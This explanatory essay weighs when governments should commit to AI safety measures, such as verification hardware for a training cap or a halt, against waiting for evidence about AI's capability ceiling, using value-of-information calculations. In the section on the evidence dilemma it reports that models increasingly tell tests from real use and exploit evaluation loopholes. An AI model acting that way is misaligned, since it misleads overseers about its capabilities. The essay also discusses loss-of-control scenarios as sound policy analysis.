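# When to commit to AI safety measures: the value of waiting to learn how capable AI can become

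## The choice between committing now and waiting to learn the ceiling

Artificial intelligence (AI) already outperforms people at many tasks, and governments and AI companies have to choose safety measures without knowing how much more capable it can become. The highest level of capability that AI can reach, in one task or across tasks, is its intelligence ceiling. The most drastic safety measures will turn out to have been unnecessary if the ceiling across tasks is low, but if it is high, some of those measures will have to be working before anyone can prove the need for them. Evidence about the ceiling accumulates with time, which is a reason to wait, but some measures take years to build and some mistakes can't be undone.

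One decision of this kind now open to states is whether to start building a system for verifying an international limit on AI training before anyone knows whether the world will need one. Training is the computation that gives an AI model its abilities, and training a leading model uses very large data centres full of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the scale of training. Neither country would have much reason to trust such a cap unless it could check that the other was complying.

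*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme it describes would require states to install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and to create a data centre, verified by both sides, that could run checks without exposing secrets. In its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify such agreements, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. An inspector who finds the chips therefore still doesn't know what they are being used for. Monitoring only the large sites would also push cheaters to spread a training run over many small ones.

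The US and China have not yet agreed to limit AI. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from several countries, concludes that the available verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. A government that starts building a verification system now may be paying for something nobody ever uses, but if it waits until the need is plain, it will then have to wait again, probably for years, while engineers build the system.

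### Three limits that people call a ceiling

How much the ceiling matters to this decision depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least three different limits.

The simplest kind of ceiling is the best possible performance in a task. In noughts and crosses, a careful child plays perfectly, so no future machine, however intelligent, will do better than draw against that child. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and in this game it is zero. Most tasks that matter have some headroom, and for many of them nobody knows how much.

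Current methods of building AI have a separate limit, which developers can't exceed by spending more on them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. People do design useful evaluations, so better performance is possible, but the result can't show whether the method has hit a lasting limit or the models are merely behind. Any plateau, meaning a slowing or stop in measured progress, is similarly ambiguous,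 because the task may leave no room for improvement, the method may be exhausted, the money may have run out, or the test may have stopped registering improvement.

Another limit applies to an AI's practical advantage over people, which is how much its superior ability lets it accomplish when others resist, compete or use AI themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That score can rise by at most 23 percentage points, but the practical advantage need not follow it. An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender with the same tool can repair flaws first, and the report leaves open which side will gain more. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often seem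 to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

The case for limiting training rests on practical advantage across many tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, without reference to test scores. Evidence about the other two limits therefore bears on the decision only indirectly. For instance, if a shortage of data or energy held back present methods, progress might stall for years and then resume once somebody found a better method. The stall would provide valuable time, but it would not lower the ceiling on practical advantage or prove that AI could never become dangerous.

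### Where AI stands in December 2026

Measured progress is speeding up. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's original chart it doubled every four months for leading models, and Newsroom America reports that in the updated version some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities needed for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. AI now also contributes to its own development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Capabilities at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude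 models, are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest results in September led its leaders and Nvidia's chief executive to invoke the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Judgment remains a weakness. Models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

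### Slow measures, permanent measures and the level that matters

A commitment is a decision to build or adopt a safety measure that is hard to reverse or slow to complete. Measures often have only one of these properties. Verification hardware is slow to put in place because engineers have to design it, rival governments have to satisfy themselves that it has no hidden functions, and data centres around the world have to install it. But it is fairly easy to abandon, because states can switch it off and write off the money if nobody needs it. A legal ban can be quicker to adopt but hard to undo once an agency exists to enforce it and companies have arranged their business around it.

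Failing to adopt a measure can also have irreversible effects. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model. A later rule against publishing dangerous weights would not affect those already in circulation.

A safety measure's danger level is the capability at which the measure must already be working, and it differs between measures. Protection against the theft of weights, for example, has to be in place as soon as a model is worth stealing for harmful purposes, which may be well before a cap on training is needed. To decide on a measure, a decision-maker needs to know whether AI's ceiling is above that measure's danger level and, if so, when AI will reach that level. How far the ceiling is above the danger level makes little difference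 to whether the measure is needed.

Companies have begun to write such levels down. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's safety policy. The company considers the threshold met when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's work is a plausible cause. This threshold is for speed, so it is related to a danger level but not the same. It is still a useful example because the words "or expects" let the company act on a forecast. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had read METR's assessment, judged the same week that the company had already met it.

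A measure's lead time is the number of months between the decision to adopt it and the day it works. The latest start date is the date when AI reaches the danger level, minus the lead time. A measure started after that will be ready too late, even if everything goes to plan.

People can sometimes repair the damage after missing the date. The point of no return is the moment after which they can no longer change the outcome. Bengio and colleagues describe "loss of control" scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. The point of no return may pass without any visible disaster. If a developer released the weights of a model that could help to make a biological weapon, the release would be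 the point of no return, although the attack might come a year later or never.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which arises because AI's capabilities change faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about its effects. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", which may become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the danger of waiting more strongly, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could "even make mitigation impossible".

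This formulation is deliberately even-handed. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies and do not weigh one error against the other, so their statement of the dilemma does not tell a reader what to do about verification. It also seems to assume that evidence becomes more conclusive with time, which their own findings give some reason to doubt. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A government that waits three years may therefore have far more data without being much more certain. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, was less neutral in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, saying that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks and that this put the matter in policymakers' hands.

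### Who would commit, who would wait and who would prepare

According to *Radical Optionality*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk on AI governance, most positions on AI regulation are close to one of two extremes, either that governments know too little and should do nothing or that they know enough and should regulate today.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would have governments commit now precisely because they do not know enough. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computation), partly because it is uncertain when further progress would produce superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher compares the situation to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake because the edge is hidden. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit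 Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the answers to come too late. These arguments all depend on AI being able to reach a dangerous level of capability. If the ceiling on practical advantage were below that level, the treaty would give up a great deal of useful technology to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen.

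In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for waiting. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A firm that can invest later, but doesn't have to, has something valuable because it can respond to what it learns. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option and lose it if they pass a law too early. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and the gain from learning something before choosing "the value of information". Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, since American agencies already have consumer-protection and product-recall powers and more than 500 relevant federal rules and standards. For existential risks, he thinks "detection is more important than prevention".

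His main target is hasty legislation by individual American states, where the argument has some force, but it applies poorly to the training limit. The option to act later is valuable only if governments can still act when new information arrives. If Harack and colleagues are right, a state that decided tomorrow to enforce a verified cap would have no means of doing so. Without those means, governments could detect developments but not stop them. Other critics object to the standard of proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically, and note that calls for more evidence delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) makes the simpler point that not acting is also a decision with its own effects.

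A middle position is to prepare now and decide later. Its most prominent statement is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed in July 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories say that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but do not ask anyone to use them yet. Fortune (2026) found the letter careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped to gather signatures, since some signatories wanted more than the letter asks for. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which goes well beyond the text he signed. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical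 Optionality*, defend a related strategy of building government capacity while avoiding overregulation in the short term.

Nuclear history offers this position some support. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, so the treaty could rely on inspectors who were already in place. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* cites that precedent in its notes but rejects the middle course, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. It disagrees with the employees about how dangerous AI is today and about whether waiting will bring better information. Even if states finished the verification system on time, they could still argue about whether the moment had come to use it, unless they had agreed beforehand on a trigger, an observable result that puts the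 limit into effect.

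## Calculating what evidence about the ceiling is worth

Waiting for better information only makes sense if the information might change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a transport policy that would reduce air pollution. The government adopts the policy if it expects to prevent more than 500 strokes. Suppose the current estimate is 600. A study that might lower the estimate to 400 is worth having, because the government could then decide against the policy. If a study could only raise the estimate to 900, it would be worth nothing to this decision, because the government would adopt the policy anyway.

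Anyone thinking of waiting for evidence about AI's ceiling can run the same test by listing the possible results and what they would do after each. If they would do the same thing after every result, they have no reason to wait for the evidence. In the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) allows one other reason for delay: the action might become more beneficial later. The post adds that delay probably reduces the action's benefit more often than it increases it.

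### Four measures under the test

Evidence about the ceiling hardly affects whether to secure model weights. An AI agent has already found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a software competition, and the model behind it was probably worth stealing. A company would want to keep such a model away from criminals even if AI never became more capable. The most expensive protection, which might keep out a determined government, could be an exception because it may only be worth its cost for much more capable models.

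*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates mitigations that developers can apply at any time from foundational research that could take many years to pay off. Developers need the first kind for models they already have, whatever the ceiling. A low ceiling would make much of the foundational research unnecessary, but research costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, so only near-conclusive evidence of a low ceiling would justify cancelling it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also counts safety research among the most robust investments, along with evaluation standards and monitoring infrastructure. The right size for the research budget probably depends more on how much protection a month of safety research provides than on the ceiling. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic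 model of slowing AI development, that nobody has measured this protection.

Verification hardware is a closer case. Strong evidence of a low ceiling would change the choice, because states could then avoid the cost of building it. But if building it takes five years of serious effort, as Harack and colleagues estimate, the evidence has to arrive before states need to start, which may be long before AI gets near the danger level.

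Evidence about the ceiling is worth most when deciding whether to halt training, because an unneeded halt would be very expensive, failing to halt when necessary could be disastrous, and results in either direction could change the choice. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how to regulate a dangerous technology, judged as of June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature. It reasoned that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The point about learning is good, but the point about harm is weaker, because a bad gamble can still turn out well, and three years without a catastrophe would also be expected if AI had not yet reached a dangerous level of capability.

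The choice about hardware affects the choice about a halt. Gan notes that to enforce a full halt, a regulator would have to observe that no computing power was training or improving models. If a government puts off the hardware until it knows whether it wants a halt, it may no longer be able to enforce one.

### What perfect knowledge would be worth

Decision analysts measure the worth of evidence by comparing the result a person can expect by choosing now with the result they can expect by choosing after learning the truth. The difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In the notation of Jackson and colleagues, where *a* is an action, *θ* stands for the unknown facts, NB is the net benefit and E is an average over what *θ* might be:

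EVPI = E[ max over *a* of NB(*a*, *θ*) ] − max over *a* of E[ NB(*a*, *θ*) ]

The two terms use the same operations in a different order. With perfect information, the person learns *θ* and then picks the best action, but without it they have to pick a single action for all values of *θ*.

van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), in *Value of Information*, lecture notes on a decision-analysis textbook, work through an investor's choice between a risky stock, a safer stock and a savings account. The market has a 0.5 chance of rising, 0.3 of staying flat and 0.2 of falling. Without advice the investor does best with the risky stock, which has an expected profit of $580. A clairvoyant who revealed the market's direction in advance would let the investor buy the risky stock before a rise and use the savings account otherwise, for an expected profit of $1,000. The clairvoyant's advice is therefore worth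 up to $420.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build verification hardware. It thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the ceiling is high, meaning that the ceiling on AI's practical advantage is above the hardware's danger level and that AI will get there. If the ceiling is high and the government is unprepared, it loses 100. Committing costs 10 and fully prevents that loss. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

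| Choice | Cost if the ceiling is low (0.7) | Cost if the ceiling is high (0.3) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never commit | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Learn the truth, free and in time, then choose | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Without evidence, the government should commit, at a cost of 10. Perfect knowledge would lower the expected cost to 3, so it is worth 7. All of that value comes from the 0.7 chance of finding out that the hardware is unnecessary and saving the 10.

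Nobody can buy perfect knowledge of the ceiling, but Richard de Neufville, in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes its value as an upper bound that lets people reject any test costing more. In this example, even a flawless research programme on the ceiling would be worth at most 7 to the government's decision about hardware.

The table also gives the probability at which the better choice changes. Committing has an expected loss of 10, and not committing has an expected loss of 100 multiplied by the probability of a high ceiling, so committing is better whenever that probability is above 0.10. In general, the threshold is the loss from committing divided by the loss that committing prevents.

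Learning exactly how high the ceiling is adds no value if the government would commit at any height above the danger level. Suppose the 0.3 chance of a high ceiling consists of a 0.1 chance that it is slightly above the danger level, with a loss of 40, and a 0.2 chance that it is far above, with a loss of 130. The average loss is still 100. A government that learned the exact height would commit in both cases, because committing costs 10, which is less than either loss. Its expected cost would again be 3, the same as if it had learned only whether the ceiling was above the danger level. Similarly, the investor would choose the savings account in both a flat market and a falling one, so telling them apart is worth nothing.

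The height of the ceiling does matter if a sufficiently capable AI could defeat the measure. For example, verification hardware might work against moderately superhuman systems but fail against much stronger ones. The government would then need to know whether the ceiling is above the level at which the hardware fails, which is another comparison with a fixed level. Whether AI could become ten or a thousand times as capable as people would matter here only if the hardware fails somewhere between those two levels.

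### Evidence that comes too late

The value of 7 assumes that the truth arrives in time to act on it. Suppose instead that the government waits, and that late evidence leaves it with the full loss. Call the chance of timely evidence *q*. If the ceiling is low, waiting costs nothing. If it is high, the government pays 10 with probability *q* and 100 otherwise. The expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × [10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 30 − 27*q*

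which is below 10 only if *q* is greater than 20/27, or about 0.74. A government that thought it had a two-in-three chance of learning the truth in time should therefore commit now.

This assumes that the government can't tell what its latest start date is. If it could, it would wait until that day, commit if the evidence still hadn't come, and lose nothing by waiting. In practice the date depends on when AI will reach the danger level, which the government is also trying to find out. More careful treatments use models that follow the decision over time and so capture its option value. The actual probability of timely evidence is an empirical question, and 0.74 is only the threshold it would have to meet.

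### What a plateau would be worth

Real evidence is imperfect, including the plateau in measured progress that is usually proposed as evidence of a low ceiling. The expected value of imperfect information is how much a signal that is sometimes wrong can be expected to improve a decision's outcome. When the signal is data from a planned study, statisticians call this the expected value of sample information. van Dorp and Mazzuchi replace the investor's clairvoyant with a fallible expert, who predicts a rise 80% of the time when the market will rise, but also 15% of the time when it will stay flat and 20% when it will fall. The expert's advice is worth $242, compared with $420 for the clairvoyant's.

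To do the same for a plateau, the government also needs the chance of seeing one if the ceiling is low and the chance of seeing one if it is high. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.4. A plateau is quite possible under a high ceiling because progress can stall for reasons unrelated to it.

Out of 1,000 governments in this position, 700 would face a low ceiling, and 560 of those would see a plateau. The other 300 would face a high ceiling, and 120 of those would see a plateau. Of the 680 governments that see a plateau, 120 face a high ceiling, so the chance of a high ceiling after a plateau is 120/680, or about 0.18. That is well below the initial 0.3 but still above 0.10, so the government should still commit. If no plateau appears, the chance rises to 180/320, or about 0.56, and the government should commit then too. Because the government should commit either way, the signal has no value for this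 decision, even though it is informative about the ceiling.

A more reliable signal is more useful. If the chance of a plateau under a high ceiling is only 0.1, 30 of those 300 governments see one, and the chance of a high ceiling after a plateau falls to 30/590, or about 0.05. The government should now hold off if it sees a plateau and commit if it doesn't.

- After a plateau, which has probability 0.59, it saves the 10 but keeps a 0.05 chance of losing 100, for an expected cost of about 5.1.
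- Without a plateau, which has probability 0.41, it pays 10.

The average is 7.1. Committing without any evidence costs 10, so the signal is worth 2.9.

The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a plateau is under a low ceiling as under a high one. It was 2 for the weaker signal and 8 for the cleaner one. The government starts with odds of 3 to 7 for a high ceiling and would stop committing at odds of 1 to 9. Dividing 3/7 by 1/9 gives 27/7, so a plateau changes the government's choice only if it is at least about 3.9 times as likely under a low ceiling.

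One way to reach a ratio of 3.9 is to rule out other explanations for a plateau, such as by checking that spending kept rising and that the test could still register gains. Another is to find several plateaus. Two independent plateaus, each with a ratio of 2, have a joint ratio of 4, which lowers the chance of a high ceiling to 0.097, just under the threshold. But the pair is worth only 0.16, because at that probability committing and not committing are almost equally good. Real plateaus would also rarely be independent. If two benchmarks level off because the same training method has stopped working, the second adds very little evidence.

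Waiting for imperfect evidence also requires more confidence that it will arrive in time. If the cleaner signal's timing is independent of the ceiling, waiting for it beats committing now only if its chance of arriving in time is above 0.87, compared with 0.74 for perfect knowledge.

### How much forecasters expect to learn

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, offers some data on how informative people expect evidence about AI to be. In April and May 2023, the researchers asked 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to find questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. At least half of each group had a question they expected to be at least 5–10% as informative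 as learning for certain whether AI causes such a catastrophe.

For a worried participant who starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe, a question of this quality has a 20% chance of an answer that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. The other answer would raise it to 29.7%. By Bayes' theorem, the reassuring answer must be about five times as likely in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one. If these figures stand in for the chance of a high ceiling in the worked example, the reassuring answer would cancel the commitment, and the question would be worth about 0.76, roughly a tenth of the value of perfect knowledge.

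Their matching question for a sceptic who starts at 1% would raise the estimate to 3.4% or lower it to 0.4%. That is a big relative change, but if committing costs 10 and the loss is 100, the sceptic wouldn't commit in either case, so the question has no value for this decision. If the loss were 500, the threshold for committing would be 2%, and the same question would be worth about 1.4. Researchers use "value of information" both for how much a result changes someone's beliefs and for how much it improves their decision, so the two are easy to confuse.

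In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight highly skilled forecasters to rate questions about AI and human extinction by how much the answers would change their beliefs. The top question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and society responds ineffectually, scored 6.34% of the maximum. A question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. Eight people are too few to put much weight on the exact figures, but the low score for parity fits what Rosenberg and colleagues found. Their worried and sceptical groups both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would go far beyond that and what would happen then. Evidence that AI can surpass people would therefore move neither group much, but evidence about whether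 it could overcome human resistance might.

### Other priors and other costs

The conclusions so far are based on one set of numbers. The table below varies the two costs and the prior, which is the chance of a high ceiling before any new evidence. The last two columns show how likely timely, perfect evidence must be to justify waiting, and the likelihood ratio at which a plateau would justify cancelling a commitment.

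| Prior | Cost of committing | Loss if unprepared | Best choice without evidence | Value of perfect knowledge | Timely evidence needed | Plateau ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10 | 100 | Commit | 7 | 0.74 | 3.9 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 100 | Commit | 8.5 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | Commit | 5 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100 | Hold off | 4.5 | Any | No commitment to cancel |
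| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | Commit | 0.7 | 0.98 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 100 | Commit | 14 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 100 | Hold off | 18 | Any | No commitment to cancel |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1,000 | Commit | 7 | 0.98 | 42 |

With costs of 10 and 100, the value of perfect knowledge peaks at 9, when the prior is 0.10. A government at this threshold has no reason to prefer either choice, so it gains most from learning the answer. The evidence is worth less the further the prior is from the threshold in either direction.

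Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 does not make knowledge more valuable, because the government was already going to commit and evidence can still save it at most 10. The larger loss does make being late more harmful, so the standard for waiting rises from 0.74 to 0.98. When a measure is cheap, higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for acting before learning more.

A higher cost of committing makes evidence more valuable. At a cost of 10, checking for the weaker plateau, with its ratio of 2, was worth nothing. At 20 it is worth 1.6, because finding a plateau would lower the probability to 0.18, below the threshold of 0.20 for committing. At 40 it is worth 5.2, because a government that was holding off would commit if there were no plateau. Suppose a research programme costs 1, verification hardware 10 and a halt 40, and each could prevent the loss by itself. The same chart of AI progress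 would then be useless for deciding about research or hardware but quite valuable for deciding about a halt.

The value of a signal also depends on the government's prior, and a sceptical government can have more reason to watch for the signal than a worried one. The weaker plateau is worth nothing to a government with a prior of 0.3 and costs of 10 and 100. It is worth 0.8 to a government with the same costs and a prior of 0.05, because continued progress would raise the chance of a high ceiling to 0.14 and lead that government to commit.

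### The objection that the numbers are invented

These calculations take probabilities as given, and critics doubt that anyone has them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using forecasts of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by using physics to extrapolate from small ones, but there is no comparable record or theory for superintelligent AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate of this risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among skilled forecasters.

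Forecasters' track records don't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports one below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one who always reported the true probabilities. They also object on grounds of legitimacy, because a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom and a guess doesn't provide one.

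The objection applies to the chance of a high ceiling at least as much as to the chance of extinction, and is a good reason not to defend any particular figure, such as 0.3. But a government that refuses to name a probability still has to choose whether to commit now. With costs of 10 and 100, a government that holds off is acting as if the chance were below 0.10.

Break-even analysis calculates that threshold, which is how likely the danger would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile. People can then argue about whether the danger is more or less likely than that. In October 2025 RAND, a research organisation, published a report built on similar logic, about what must be true for the benefits of measures against AI risks to justify their costs. People who disagree widely about the probability can still agree on whether it is above the threshold. One of the sceptics in the project run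 by Rosenberg and colleagues thought "there should be no difference in the policy response" whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

The scenario in Gan is a less artificial example. It uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Doing safety research first would lower this to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. (The 8% assumes less productive safety research than the 75% does, so the comparison is conservative.) Gan measures risk and services in separate units, but dividing 13% by the 67-point reduction in risk shows that the policy is worthwhile if avoiding the catastrophe is worth more than about a fifth of five years' services. If the full-speed risk is only 5%, and the other risks in the scenario shrink in proportion,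 avoiding the catastrophe has to be worth more than about 2.8 times five years' services. Many people would still value permanent control of the future more than that.

Another reply is to run the calculation with a range of priors. Besides the 75%, Gan cites a forecasting group's 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%, and the sceptics' figure is 0.12%. These figures describe different events over different periods, so they only roughly approximate the chance of the loss in the worked example. A measure that costs 1 is worth taking at every one of them except 0.12%. One that costs 10 is worth taking at 25% and 75% and breaks even at 10%, and one that costs 40 is worth taking only at 75%. The choice of prior therefore hardly affects the case for the measure that costs 1, but the case for the halt depends on it almost entirely. The complaint about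 legitimacy is also strongest against the halt, because a halt restricts other people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a company deciding how well to guard its own models.

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Analysts use them under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the odds. One of the best known is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. In the worked example, committing causes a regret of 10 if the ceiling is low and none if it is high. Not committing causes no regret if the ceiling is low and 90 if it is high, since the government loses 100 when it could have paid 10. The rule therefore favours committing. It would also favour the halt that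 costs 40, because the largest regret is 40 with the halt and 60 without it. But at a prior of 0.3 that the ceiling is high, the halt costs more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

The rule relies on probabilities more than it seems to. With two outcomes and a fixed loss from committing, it gives the same answer as assuming that high and low ceilings are equally likely. It is also very sensitive to which harms people include. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic interventions against superintelligence could make things much worse. If the loss from an unneeded halt were 70 instead of 40, the largest regret from halting would exceed the largest regret from not halting, and the recommendation would change from halting to not halting. Deciding whether 70 is realistic takes as much judgment as estimating the probability.

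Worst-case guarantees have the same limitation. Gan looks for rules that keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a fixed cap, and development delays under a fixed limit, for every level of safety-research productivity that a regulator cannot rule out. The regulator doesn't have to assign probabilities to these levels, but still has to decide which levels are too unlikely to plan for. In the main scenario, no rule can meet both limits unless the regulator can rule out productivity below 57% of the central estimate, and if productivity could be arbitrarily low, no such guarantee is possible.

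## Models of acting before and after learning

The calculations so far involve a single decision, with evidence arriving either before it or too late to affect it. But governments can make most real commitments now, later or in stages. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how to make such choices when some steps are permanent and information improves over time.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered wild land that an owner could develop now or later, but could never restore. If the owner will know more later about what the untouched land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit that is left out when comparing expected values. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974)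 called the resulting bias towards preservation the irreversibility effect.

Two periods are enough to show it. Let *a* be the net benefit of having the land developed in the first period and *θ* the net benefit in the second. The owner doesn't know *θ* now but will know it before the second period starts, and it is negative if preservation turns out to be better. The two choices are worth

Develop now: *a* + E[*θ*]

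Preserve now, then decide: E[ max(*θ*, 0) ]

Suppose *a* is 1 and *θ* is equally likely to be 10 or −8. Developing now has an expected value of 2. An owner who preserves the land and then learns *θ* develops it later only if *θ* is 10, for an expected value of 5. An owner who preserves the land but learns nothing develops it later, for an expected value of 1. The quasi-option value is therefore 5 − 1 = 4. It changes the decision, because developing now is better than preserving the land without learning but worse than preserving it and learning *θ*.

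Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to firms. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) describes the case they considered, in which a firm cannot reverse an investment and its uncertain returns become clearer if the firm waits. The firm should often wait even when it expects to make a profit. Their "option value" is how much better waiting is than investing now, which in the land example is 5 − 2 = 3. The OECD notes that the two concepts are distinct despite their confusingly similar names.

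### The two irreversibilities

Arrow and Fisher studied destruction that can't be undone, and Dixit and Pindyck studied spending that can't be recovered. Deciding when to commit to a safety measure can involve both, since a government that commits may never get its money back, and one that waits may suffer a harm it can never repair.

Take the government that is deciding whether to commit to a measure before it knows whether the ceiling is high. Let *p* be the chance of a high ceiling, *K* the cost of the measure, and *L* the loss if the ceiling is high and the measure isn't ready. If the measure proves unnecessary, the government recovers a share *r* of its cost. If the ceiling is high and the government waits, there is a chance *m* that the harm becomes permanent before it can act. The expected costs are

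Commit now: *K* − (1 − *p*)*rK*

Wait, then decide: *p*[*mL* + (1 − *m*)*K*]

Rearranging these shows that committing now is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*K* < *pm*(*L* − *K*)

The left side is the expected waste on a measure that proves unnecessary, and the right side is the expected extra loss from being late. If the government could recover the measure's whole cost, the left side would be zero and the government should act at once, however small the risk of being late. If it could never be late, the right side would be zero and the government should wait.

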